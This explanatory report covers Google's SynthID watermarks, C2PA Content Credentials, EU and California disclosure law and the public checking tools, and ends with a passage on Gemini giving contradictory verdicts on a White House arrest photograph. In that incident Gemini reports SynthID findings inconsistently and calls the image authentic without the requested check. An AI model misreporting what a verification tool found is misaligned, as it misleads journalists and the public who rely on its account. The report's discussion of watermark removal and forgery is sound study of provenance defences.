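# Google's provenance measures for AI-generated content: SynthID, C2PA and disclosure labels

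## What content provenance is and why Google took it up

Provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was made or edited. It might include the camera and date for a photograph, or the company and model for the output of generative AI, which is software that produces new images, video, audio or text on request. Google offers several generative AI models to the public, mainly through Gemini, its AI assistant. Since 2023 it has developed three ways of attaching provenance to their output: a hidden watermark, a signed record in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored alongside the content) and a visible label.

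### Provenance and AI detection

Provenance differs from AI detection in method and in what it can establish, though public debate often treats them as the same thing. A statistical detector examines a file for traces that generative models tend to leave and estimates how likely it is that a machine made it. The chipmaker Nvidia released such a detector for newsrooms in summer 2026. It scores each frame of a video and gives an overall probability that the footage is synthetic. EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union publication, got mixed results from the demo.

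A provenance check looks for a mark that a known system deliberately added. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) argue in *SynthID-Image*, the paper on the image watermark from Google's AI lab DeepMind, that statistical detectors, which work without such a mark, are generally less reliable. They add that even a reliable detector usually could not identify an image's specific source, and they expect detection to get harder as models improve. DeepMind has an interest in promoting its own watermark, so its view of detectors deserves some caution, but it is right that knowing an image is AI-generated is not enough to attribute it to Google's model.

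The one clear advantage of statistical detection is that anyone can use it on any file, including output from models whose makers don't mark it. A provenance check gives the same negative result for a genuine photograph, a fake from an unmarked model and a Google picture that has lost its mark, so a negative result is not evidence that a picture is real.

### The three measures

SynthID is DeepMind's family of watermarks for AI-generated images, video, audio and text. In an image, the watermark is a set of changes to the pixels that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. It can also carry a payload, a string of bits that encodes information beyond the watermark's presence. Because the watermark is part of the content itself, a copy of the image's pixels also contains it.

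Content Credentials are a signed record of how a file was created and edited. They follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body with Google on its steering committee. The issuer adds a digital signature, a cryptographic code that lets anyone check whether the record has changed since it was signed. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is stored as metadata, which software can remove without altering the image. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the signature reveals tampering but does not prevent removal.

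A disclosure label is a visible notice that content was made or altered with AI. It may be a mark on the image or a line of text that a platform shows beside a post. It is the only one of Google's measures that informs people who have not thought to check.

### A flood picture, from Gemini to a repost

Suppose someone asks Gemini for a realistic picture of a flooded high street and posts it on a social network as news. Another user takes a screenshot and shares it on a second network.

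An image from Gemini can carry a SynthID watermark, Content Credentials and a visible mark in one corner. According to Gowal and colleagues, SynthID covers all of Google's AI-generated imagery. Content Credentials came to the Gemini app in November 2025 with images from the Nano Banana Pro model, as Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

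Social networks usually compress and resize a picture when someone posts it. DeepMind designed SynthID to withstand such everyday changes, so the watermark normally survives, as does anything printed on the picture. The Content Credentials survive only if the network's software preserves them, and Gowal and colleagues note that metadata is often lost by accident. A network that reads the credentials on upload can still put its own label beside the post.

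Taking a screenshot does the most damage to provenance information. The phone creates a new file from what the display shows, without the original file's Content Credentials. The platform's label is also lost unless the user captures the surrounding page, and even then anyone can crop it out. The watermark normally carries over with the picture, though cropping and rescaling can weaken it. Photographing the display with a second device is harsher on the watermark. EBU Spotlight found a case in which SynthID's detector missed a Google image in a photo of a screen. Other companies' watermarks have similar weaknesses. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Meta's detector, which looks for a different watermark, failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping.

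Reposting the picture on a second network compresses it again. The watermark will usually still be readable, although heavy compression or extensive editing can defeat the detector. The file arrives without a signed record, so the second network can't use one to build a label. A user scrolling past sees what looks like a real flood. Someone who doubts the picture can upload it to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it, and will probably get the right answer. By this stage the protection depends on someone being suspicious enough to check, and a convincing picture of a plausible event may never raise that suspicion.

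### Who does the work at Google

DeepMind builds SynthID. Trust and Safety, which handles abuse of Google's products, shares the public policy role. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president for science and strategic initiatives, and Laurie Richardson, vice president of Trust and Safety, both signed the November 2025 post that opened SynthID checks to Gemini users. The C2PA work involves more of the company, and Kohli and Richardson list YouTube, Search, Pixel phones and Google Photos among the products included.

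Gowal and colleagues write that the teams building generative models are keen to release their most powerful models, and that in the race for quality "watermarking can be an afterthought". The watermark therefore has to leave image quality intact, and DeepMind aims to add no more than a single-digit percentage to the time it takes to generate an image. Pressure from outside the company pushes these teams to give watermarking more priority, at first through promises and later through law.

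### From voluntary promises to legal duties

In July 2023, Google and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to develop provenance systems, watermarks or both for audio and visual content produced by their new public models, and to offer tools for checking whether an item came from their own systems. The commitments set no penalty. Google announced SynthID for images the following month, too soon for the pledge to have prompted the work, but the company had now promised governments something it might otherwise have treated as optional.

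The Munich election accord followed in February 2024, when Google and other large technology companies promised at the Munich Security Conference to act against AI-generated audio, video and images that deceive voters, for instance by faking a candidate's voice or giving false information about how to vote. They agreed to pursue provenance signals, among other methods. The accord was voluntary too, and it dealt with that year's elections.

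#### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, legally requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, have separate duties. They must disclose deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. EBU Spotlight overstates the Act's requirements when it says that all AI-generated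 content must be labelled. In the flood example, Google must add the machine-readable mark. A company that published the picture as a scene from a real town would have to visibly disclose that it was AI-generated. A private prankster would not, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). That date has passed, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though the Commission recommends adding one where feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual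 turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, define the scope of Article 50. A separate code of practice sets out practical measures for complying with it. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) reported. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must satisfy national authorities that their own methods are adequate. The code generally calls for several layers of machine-readable marking because one can survive when another is lost. In the case of the flood picture, a screenshot destroys the signed record but normally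 leaves the watermark in place.

In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, announced the decision to sign on 24 July. The signatory list that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November places Google under Section 1, which covers marking and detection by providers, but not under Section 2, which covers labelling by deployers. Massin also cautioned that more regulation while the technology is still evolving could harm Europe's competitiveness, and that large numbers of overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to find clear context. The second concern applies mainly to visible labels, because the machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires of Google don't change what a viewer sees.

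#### California

California's governor approved the state's AI Transparency Act in September 2024. An amending law, California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duties. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Becker's office, quotes a statement in which the chairs of the European code's working group on marking credited the Californian law with an "instrumental role" in their own rules. The two sets of rules are similar in content, but California's marking duty covers only images, video and audio, while the European one also covers text.

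The state rewrote the law within two months. Senate Bill 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, took effect on 30 September 2026. It removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the law now covers the maker of almost any generative system available to Californians. It also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. A company like Google still has two main duties under the law.

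- **A hidden disclosure.** As far as is technically feasible, every image, video or audio file that the system creates or substantially alters must carry the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and work with recognised industry standards.
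- **A free checking tool.** The public must be able to upload a file or give a link and find out whether the provider's own system made or altered the content. The provider may restrict access where necessary to prevent misuse, and may send users to another company's tool if that tool meets the same requirements.

None of Google's measures easily fits the description of the hidden disclosure on its own. Content Credentials have room for every field but do not survive a screenshot, while a watermark is more likely to survive but holds much less data. The law allows the disclosure to link instead to a permanent web page that holds the details. The bill also changed the original act's term "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the software looks for one company's marks.

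The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. One continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, a small sum for Google compared with the European maximum. The governor approved a ban on deleting digital watermarks the same day he signed Senate Bill 1000, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The ban applies to people who strip marks from content, whom the duties on AI companies do not cover.

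The act will extend to large online platforms from 1 January 2027 and to manufacturers of cameras, phones and other recording devices from 1 January 2028, TechInformed reports. YouTube and Google Search appear to meet the act's definition of a large platform, and Pixel phones appear to meet its definition of a recording device.

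## How the SynthID watermark works and how well it holds

European and Californian law both require marks that are hard to lose, and Google relies mainly on SynthID to meet that requirement. Gowal and colleagues described the image version in October 2025, after Google had used it for about two years.

### Adding and finding the image watermark

SynthID uses two neural networks to watermark images and detect the watermark. After a generative model finishes an image, the encoder returns a nearly identical copy with small changes to the pixels. The decoder, which runs inside the detector, scores any image for how strongly those changes show up in it.

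DeepMind trains the two networks together. The encoder marks an image, and software then applies a random everyday edit, such as compression, rotation or a colour filter, to both the marked copy and the unmarked original. The decoder has to classify each one correctly. Every mistake adds to a penalty, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. The encoder ends up making changes that survive editing, and the decoder ends up able to find them. In symbols, the objective is

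$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is an image, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $\tau$ a random edit. $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked", and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and edits. The condition on the right keeps the watermark invisible. In it, $d$ measures how different the marked and unmarked versions look, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference DeepMind will accept.

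The objective for the payload is similar, except that the decoder must recover a string of bits. DeepMind treats detection and payload recovery as separate problems, so the detector can still find a watermark when editing has garbled the payload.

Other developers build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the watermark to the design of one model. Google runs many models and keeps replacing them, so with that approach its detector would have to look for a different watermark from each model. With SynthID, one encoder can serve every model, and the payload can record which model made the image. Engineers can also fix the watermark or switch it off without changing the model. However, SynthID slightly alters every image it marks and adds a little to the time needed to produce it.

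The design also has a long-term drawback, because Google can improve the decoder at any time but can't recall images already in circulation. If an encoder has a weakness, every image it marked may keep that weakness, and later detectors must still recognise the old watermark.

Watermarking involves a trade-off among image quality, robustness and payload size. Stronger changes to the pixels are easier to detect after editing and can hold more bits, but people are more likely to notice them. Plain images, such as a logo in two flat colours, are the hardest to watermark because they have almost none of the texture that hides changes in a photograph of a forest. Gowal and colleagues say DeepMind can leave nearly uniform images unmarked, which qualifies their statement that SynthID covers all of Google's AI-generated imagery.

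### From a score to a decision

The decoder's score does not settle whether an image carries the watermark. DeepMind's method is to compare it with the scores of a large calibration set, a collection of images that are known to be unmarked. Suppose the set has 9,999 images and 4 of them score at least as high as the upload. The method adds one to both numbers to count the upload itself, which gives

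$$p=\frac{4+1}{9{,}999+1}=\frac{5}{10{,}000}=0.05\%$$

An unmarked image would therefore score this high about five times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.05%). If DeepMind allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector reports a watermark. If 12 calibration images had scored as high, p would be 0.13% and the detector would not report one.

A second comparison, with images known to carry the watermark, shows whether the score is too low for a marked image. A heavily edited picture may have a score plausible for either group, and the detector can then return "unsure". This third option lets DeepMind limit both false alarms and missed watermarks.

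The method makes no assumption about how scores are spread, but it needs calibration images that resemble what people upload. If they don't, the real false positive rate can be higher than the chosen limit. Even if the rate stays within the limit, there can be many errors at Google's scale. At 0.1%, a billion unmarked images could produce a million false alarms. Google updated its public detector in October 2026 after the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found it flagging apparently real images.

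### DeepMind's tests

Gowal and colleagues published results for SynthID-O, the variant Google offers to partners, which fits a 136-bit payload into a 512 by 512 pixel image. They compared it with seven versions of other watermarks that also work on finished images.

The first test measured visible damage. Human raters looked for flaws in 1,000 images from Google's Imagen model, without knowing which versions carried a watermark. Each method received 5,000 ratings of watermarked images and 5,000 of unmarked ones. SynthID-O caused the smallest increase in reported flaws. StegaStamp, a method from 2020, caused the largest increase in exchange for surviving noise and compression as well as or slightly better than SynthID-O.

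The second test measured detection on 10,000 photographs under 30 kinds of edit, first at random strength and then at the most severe setting. DeepMind set every detector to an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the severe edits. Meta's Watermark Anything was the closest competitor overall. The table gives the true positive rate for both.

| Edits | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything |
|---|---:|---:|
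| None | 100% | 100% |
| All edits, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All edits, most severe | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Colour changes, most severe | 100% | 84.00% |
| Cropping, rotation and other spatial edits, most severe | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined, most severe | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Under the severe edits, SynthID-O missed about 28 marked images in 10,000, while Watermark Anything missed about 1,660. The payload was more fragile. When DeepMind combined several severe edits, the decoder read 89.46% of the bits correctly, leaving about 14 of the 136 wrong before any error correction. The detector could usually still find the watermark in these images, but a service that uses the payload to identify the source would need to add redundancy to it.

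Google ran these tests itself, under conditions that suited its system. DeepMind chose the edits and trains SynthID on a wide range of similar ones, while the competing methods ran on their default settings. The main results use SynthID-O's own image size, though an appendix repeats the test at other sizes. The variant that marks Google's own images may perform differently. Most importantly, "most severe" refers to ordinary edits at full strength, so the figures are good evidence of how the watermark holds up to careless reposting, but little evidence of how it holds up to deliberate attempts to defeat the detector.

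In the summer of 2026, a fabricated image of US senator Mitch McConnell spread during speculation about his health. People took screenshots of it and shared them across several platforms, but the watermark was still readable, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This is consistent with the results for everyday edits, but a single success doesn't establish a detection rate, and the detector failed on EBU Spotlight's photo of a screen.

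### Marking text

SynthID marks video by changing the pixels of every frame and audio by changing the sound wave. Text has no fine detail that can be changed without a reader seeing it, so SynthID marks text by influencing which words the model picks as it writes.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024) describes the method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and draws one at random using those probabilities. SynthID replaces that single draw with a small knockout tournament.

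Suppose the text so far is "After the storm the streets were", and the tournament has three rounds. The model draws eight candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities and gets "wet" three times, "flooded" twice, "quiet" twice and "empty" once. A secret key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each round. The word with the higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random.

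1. In the first round "wet" scores 0 and the others score 1. "Flooded", "quiet" and "empty" each beat a "wet", and the other "flooded" wins its tie with the other "quiet".
2. In the second round "quiet" scores 0 while "flooded" and "empty" score 1. One "flooded" beats "quiet", and "empty" wins its tie with the other "flooded".
3. In the final "flooded" scores 1 and "empty" scores 0, so the model writes "flooded".

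The sentence reads normally, but "flooded" scores 1 in all three rounds. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores for a whole text and average them. The average should be about a half for ordinary text and higher for marked text. The detector doesn't need the language model, so checking takes little compute. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments, because each extra round adds evidence per token, though less than the one before.

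The scores change with the preceding words, so the tournament does not permanently favour "flooded" over "wet". With two candidates in every match, each token's probability of selection, averaged over the random scores, stays exactly as the model set it. Adding candidates to each match makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts these probabilities.

The method needs the model to have more than one plausible next word. If the model is almost certain to answer "Paris", all the candidates in the tournament will be "Paris", and choosing between them cannot embed a watermark. Short texts also give the detector too little evidence. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says that the watermark survives cropping and light paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

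DeepMind also tested the text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses to live users. It compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on marked and unmarked answers, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that satisfaction did not change. The trial is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't bother users, but it did not measure how well the detector works on text that people have copied and reworked.

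Google says that Gemini text carries the watermark. The company began marking text in the Gemini app and on the web in May 2024. Developers can also get text through the Gemini API, the interface for building other software on the model. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, a staff member first said that this text had no watermark. In August, after checking with colleagues, the same person corrected the answer and said that API text is marked, as is text from Google AI Studio, the company's tool for trying out its models.

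Outsiders can't verify this themselves, because no public tool can check text from Gemini, as a later staff reply in the thread confirmed. Google released the code for the text watermark in 2024, but its detector works only for developers who run their own models and hold their own keys. A teacher therefore can't use SynthID to find out whether Gemini wrote a student's essay.

### Growth and adoption

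Google said in May 2025 that it had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content. A year later, it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years' worth of audio, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* (2026). By 7 October 2026, the number of images and videos had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google therefore marked an average of more than half a billion images and videos a day between the last two announcements.

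The early figures in the series may mix different units. Gowal and colleagues describe their ten billion as "images and video frames", while the May 2026 figure counts whole videos, and even a short video has hundreds of frames. None of the totals shows what share of AI-generated content carries the watermark, which matters more to someone checking a file.

Adoption by other companies has raised that share. Nvidia uses SynthID on output from its Cosmos video models, and OpenAI added it to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026. PPC Land also lists Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Massin listed Apple as a partner in July 2026.

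The public can't check files from every SynthID partner. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, counted only four companies at the October launch. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* names Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, says Apple will follow "soon" and doesn't mention ElevenLabs. In August 2026, Anthropic chose instead to use its own watermark for text and C2PA records for files.

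### Criticisms and replies

SynthID can only identify output from companies that use it, a limit that ADM+S, an Australian research centre, stresses in *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*. Its example, that the tool would not flag something made with ChatGPT, is out of date for new images, but the limit still applies to every model that doesn't use the watermark. Someone planning a deception can choose one of those models. SynthID is therefore most useful against people who didn't plan ahead, or who reposted a picture without knowing where it came from.

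Google's answer is to sign up more companies. That works for models that run on a company's own servers, but it is harder for open models, which people can download and alter. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark is particularly easy to defeat when its encoder or decoder is public, and they list better security for open models as future work. They also expect to need methods for content that is only partly watermarked.

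Nadav Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that these tools may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. SynthID never certifies anything as genuine, so the danger for Google is that users may take "no watermark found" to mean "real". Wider adoption could make that mistake more tempting, because the detector would be right more often.

A determined person can sometimes remove an invisible watermark from an image, and University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* treats this as a weakness of the technique in general. In April 2026 Google denied that a tool published by the developer Alosh Denny could systematically remove SynthID, according to an article from The Verge reproduced in techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*. The Verge's writer had not tried the tool and saw no sign that unskilled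 users could rely on it. Denny conceded that the tool could at best confuse the decoder and that the watermark was still there. That may be enough to deceive someone, since a person checking the picture gets no warning whether the watermark is gone or only unreadable.

**Forgery.** An attacker might instead try to make the detector report a watermark in a genuine photograph. A politician caught on camera could then cite the result to dismiss the picture as AI-generated. DeepMind trains the encoder to fit each watermark to its own image, so a pattern copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest keeping a compact description of every generated image in a database. The detector would accept a watermark only if the picture also matched a stored entry, which would make forgery much harder. But storage costs and false matches grow with the database,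 so Google would probably have to delete entries after a time. Older images would then lose the extra protection.

Google keeps the image decoder on its own servers. It has a sound security reason to do so, because an attacker with a copy could test changes without limit until one worked. But this also prevents outside researchers from measuring error rates on the scale of DeepMind's own tests, and PPC Land objects that checking an image means handing it to the company that made the watermark. Gowal and colleagues would like to add cryptographic signatures that anyone could verify, but they expect this to need larger payloads, which would make it harder to keep the watermark both invisible and robust.

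Google DeepMind makes modest claims for SynthID. It wrote in its 2024 announcement of the text watermark that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" and was not designed to stop motivated attackers directly, though it could make misuse harder. Gowal and colleagues write that the image watermark alone "will not solve many of the problems we set out to alleviate", and they name misinformation, impersonation and copyright tracking. They think it has to work alongside other tools, including C2PA, and that the major AI companies and governments have to adopt those tools and show the results to the public.

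## C2PA Content Credentials and the tools for checking a file

A SynthID result can link a picture to an AI model, but it can't show that a picture came from a camera. Content Credentials can show either origin, because makers of cameras, editing apps and AI models can all build the C2PA standard into their products.

### How a signed record works

Creating a record takes three steps, and checking it takes a fourth.

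1. The software that produces the file lists claims about it, such as "captured with a camera" or "created with generative AI".
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's data. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, so including the hash in the record links the claims to this exact file.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. A certificate connects the matching public key to a named company or product.
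4. Anyone who receives the file can run a checking program. The program tests the signature with the public key, computes the hash again to see whether the file has changed, and compares the certificate with a list of trusted signers.

The list is necessary because anyone can generate a key pair and sign a record in Google's name. Gemini, which can check Content Credentials as well as SynthID, uses C2PA's list of conforming products. Gemini may not accept records from other products as valid, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

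### A Pixel photograph and an AI edit

Suppose the flood in the earlier example really happened. A resident photographs the high street with a Pixel 10, then removes a parked car from the picture with Magic Eraser, an AI tool in Google Photos.

The camera app signs the original photo as a camera capture. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google protects this step. A security chip in the phone generates and stores the private key, which makes the key very hard to steal. Google issues the certificate after checking that the request comes from a genuine phone, a certified version of Android and a registered app, but it doesn't ask who the user is. Each key signs only one photo, so nobody can link two pictures to the same phone by comparing keys.

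Certificates expire, and a trusted time-stamp shows that the certificate was still valid when the photo was taken. A phone normally needs an internet connection to get a time-stamp. The Pixel 10 has a secure clock that its owner can't change, so it can issue its own time-stamps offline as long as it stays on. The camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines, though Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the protection depends on up-to-date security patches.

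When the resident saves the edit, the pixels no longer match the original hash. Google Photos adds the AI edit to the file's history and signs the updated record. The "How this was made" panel should now show both "Media captured with a camera" and "Edited with AI tools". According to Google's help pages for Photos, cropping and other ordinary edits appear separately as "Edited with non-AI tools".

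An editing app that doesn't support the standard would change the pixels without updating the record. The next check would fail, even if the resident had only cropped the picture. The error shows that something changed outside the signed history, but not what changed or whether anyone meant to deceive.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves who signed the record and that neither the record nor the file has changed since, but Google Cloud warns developers that it does not prove the record's claims are true. An AI-generated picture counts as "authentic" under the standard if its credentials are valid. Even a true claim can mislead. For example, if someone used a Pixel 10 to photograph a screen showing Gemini's image of a fictional flood, the record would correctly describe the photo as a camera capture.

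A platform that strips a file's metadata removes the claims, the hash and the signature together. Checking software then has nothing to test and can't distinguish the file from one that never had a record. An AI-generated picture from Google may still have its watermark, but an unedited photograph never had one. The resident's genuine picture would therefore lose its only built-in proof of origin, and the resident would have to produce the original file. Some companies' apps store the record online instead of in the file, but neither Gemini nor Google Photos can read records stored that way.

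Lynch and Hanna give a good reason for signing camera photos. They cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels only on AI content wrongly assume that everything else is real. Google would rather divide media into files with verifiable proof of their origin and files without it. But few cameras sign their photos yet, so almost every genuine picture falls into the group without proof, along with any fake that has lost its record.

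### Google's promises and what has shipped

C2PA (2024) announced on 8 February 2024 that Google had joined its steering committee, whose members included Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Sony. Google agreed to help develop the standard and promote its adoption. The announcement describes Google as "actively exploring" how to include Content Credentials in its own products, but lists no products and gives no deadline.

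The Pixel 10 followed in 2025, with credentials on every JPEG photo from its camera app. That November, Google began adding them to images from Nano Banana Pro in the Gemini app, in its advertising service and in Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers. Google Cloud now lists 21 model versions, including previews, whose output Google signs automatically. The list covers Gemini's image models, the Veo video models and the Lyria 3 music models, but not Imagen, Google's other family of image models.

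Tools for reading the records arrived more slowly. In November 2025, Kohli and Richardson said that Gemini would support C2PA checks "over time". The checks began to reach users on 19 May 2026, according to the copy of Google's announcement in traeai's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. They work on the web and on Android, but in August Google still described the iPhone version as coming "soon". Google Photos also displays the records on phones. Sood (2026) reported in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Google Messages had added this feature for Android users by September. The apps don't all read the same files because Google Photos supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard, while Gemini needs 2.2 or later.

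It is unclear whether Google has kept two other promises from May 2026: to extend signing to video on Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones "in the coming weeks", and to bring C2PA checks to Search and Chrome "in the coming months". Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature can tell you if an image was* describes a Google demonstration in which the tool identified a picture as a Pixel photo later edited with AI in Google Photos. But Google DeepMind's October page about SynthID mentions only watermark checks in Search and Chrome.

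### From a trial portal to a public one

On 20 May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website of the same name where early testers could check files for SynthID watermarks, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google opened image checks to the public through the Gemini app on 20 November. Video checks followed in December, and audio checks were available by May 2026.

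Google added SynthID checks to Search on 19 May 2026, and then to Chrome. In Search, users could start a check from Google Lens, the AI Mode page or Circle to Search, which looks up whatever a person circles on a phone screen. On 7 October Google opened the SynthID Detector portal to the public worldwide, in English. By then people were making more than a million checks a day in Search, Gemini and Chrome (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). Google was marking several hundred new images and videos for every check.

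The portal accepts images, video and audio but not text, which Kohli's 2025 announcement had included. It highlights the watermarked segments of a video or audio file. Rijo reports that it gives only an overall result for an image, whereas the trial version was supposed to show which areas probably carried the watermark.

The portal requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, objects that people without one can't check a file, and a Google representative confirmed that there was no other way to log in. The portal also sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. Gemini allows checks of about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in any 24-hour period. That is enough for a curious reader,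 but a newsroom could use up the allowance on one busy story. In May 2026 Google launched an alternative for businesses with a group of trusted partners, the AI Content Detection API on its paid Google Cloud platform.

The main advantage of the portal is that it recognises watermarks from several companies. The other tools are narrower.

| Tool | SynthID watermarks it recognises | Checks Content Credentials? |
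|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao; Apple "soon" | No |
| Gemini app | Google only | Yes, on the web and Android |
| Search and Chrome | Google | Promised; release unclear |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI only | Yes |

Before October, someone with a screenshot of a ChatGPT image could upload it to Gemini and get a negative result, even though the picture carried a SynthID watermark. They had to guess the source and use OpenAI's page instead. The portal solves that problem for the companies it covers, but it doesn't read Content Credentials, so a thorough check of an original file still takes two tools.

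### What a result means

A "Watermark detected" result means that an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. A real photograph with one small AI edit can get the same result as an entirely synthetic picture, and someone may have changed either image after the watermark was added.

"Watermark not detected" means that the portal found no confident signal. According to Rijo, Google acknowledges in the portal's FAQ that this doesn't rule out AI, and recommends collecting more than one piece of evidence before deciding. On its help page for Gemini, Google incorrectly tells users that a negative result means its AI did not create or edit the picture, though it acknowledges further down that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. Gemini can also report an unclear result, for example because an AI edit was too small.

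A positive result is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how common marked files are among those that people check. The portal publishes no error rates. DeepMind's test of SynthID-O, the variant for partners, gives a rough idea, with a true positive rate of 99.72% and a false positive rate of 0.1% under severe edits. If $m$ is the share of files that carry the watermark, the share of positive results that are false is

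$$\frac{0.001\,(1-m)}{0.001\,(1-m)+0.9972\,m}$$

Suppose people check a million files and 1% of them, or 10,000, carry the watermark. The detector flags 9,972 of these. It also flags 0.1% of the 990,000 unmarked files, which is 990. About 9% of the positive results are false (990 out of 10,962). If 10% of the files carry the watermark, there are 99,720 true positives and 900 false ones, and the false share falls to about 0.9%.

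The same detector is therefore more trustworthy on pictures that already look suspicious than on a large archive of press photographs, where marked files should be rare. The portal's actual error rates could be lower or higher than these. Google says in the FAQ that false alarms happen only "in very rare cases", but Full Fact's findings in October confirm they are a practical concern.

Missed watermarks are less of a problem in this example. With 1% of the files marked, only 28 of the 989,038 negative results are watermarked files that the detector missed, though that count leaves out AI-generated files that never had a watermark.

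### Two failures in Gemini

These calculations assume that the user sees the detector's actual result, but in Gemini the user sees a chatbot's reply instead. Kohli and Richardson wrote at the November 2025 launch that Gemini would check for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" in its reply. This went badly wrong in two incidents in 2026.

#### The White House photograph

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how the news site tried to find out whether Google's AI had altered the picture.

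Journalists at The Intercept gave Gemini three files: the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini replied that, based on SynthID, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two. It described Noem's version as apparently the original. The Intercept published a story based on this result.

A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked for the files. The Intercept sent them and ran the check again. Gemini did not mention SynthID, though the journalists had asked for it by name. It called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which matched Noem's picture but not the White House's. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini mentioned SynthID but reported that Google AI had not made the image.

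Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first prompt. The Intercept had not saved it, but gave Google details of the prompt and the files so that it could search its logs. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager at Google, said that staff were trying to understand the discrepancy. After further questions, Jabbari wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

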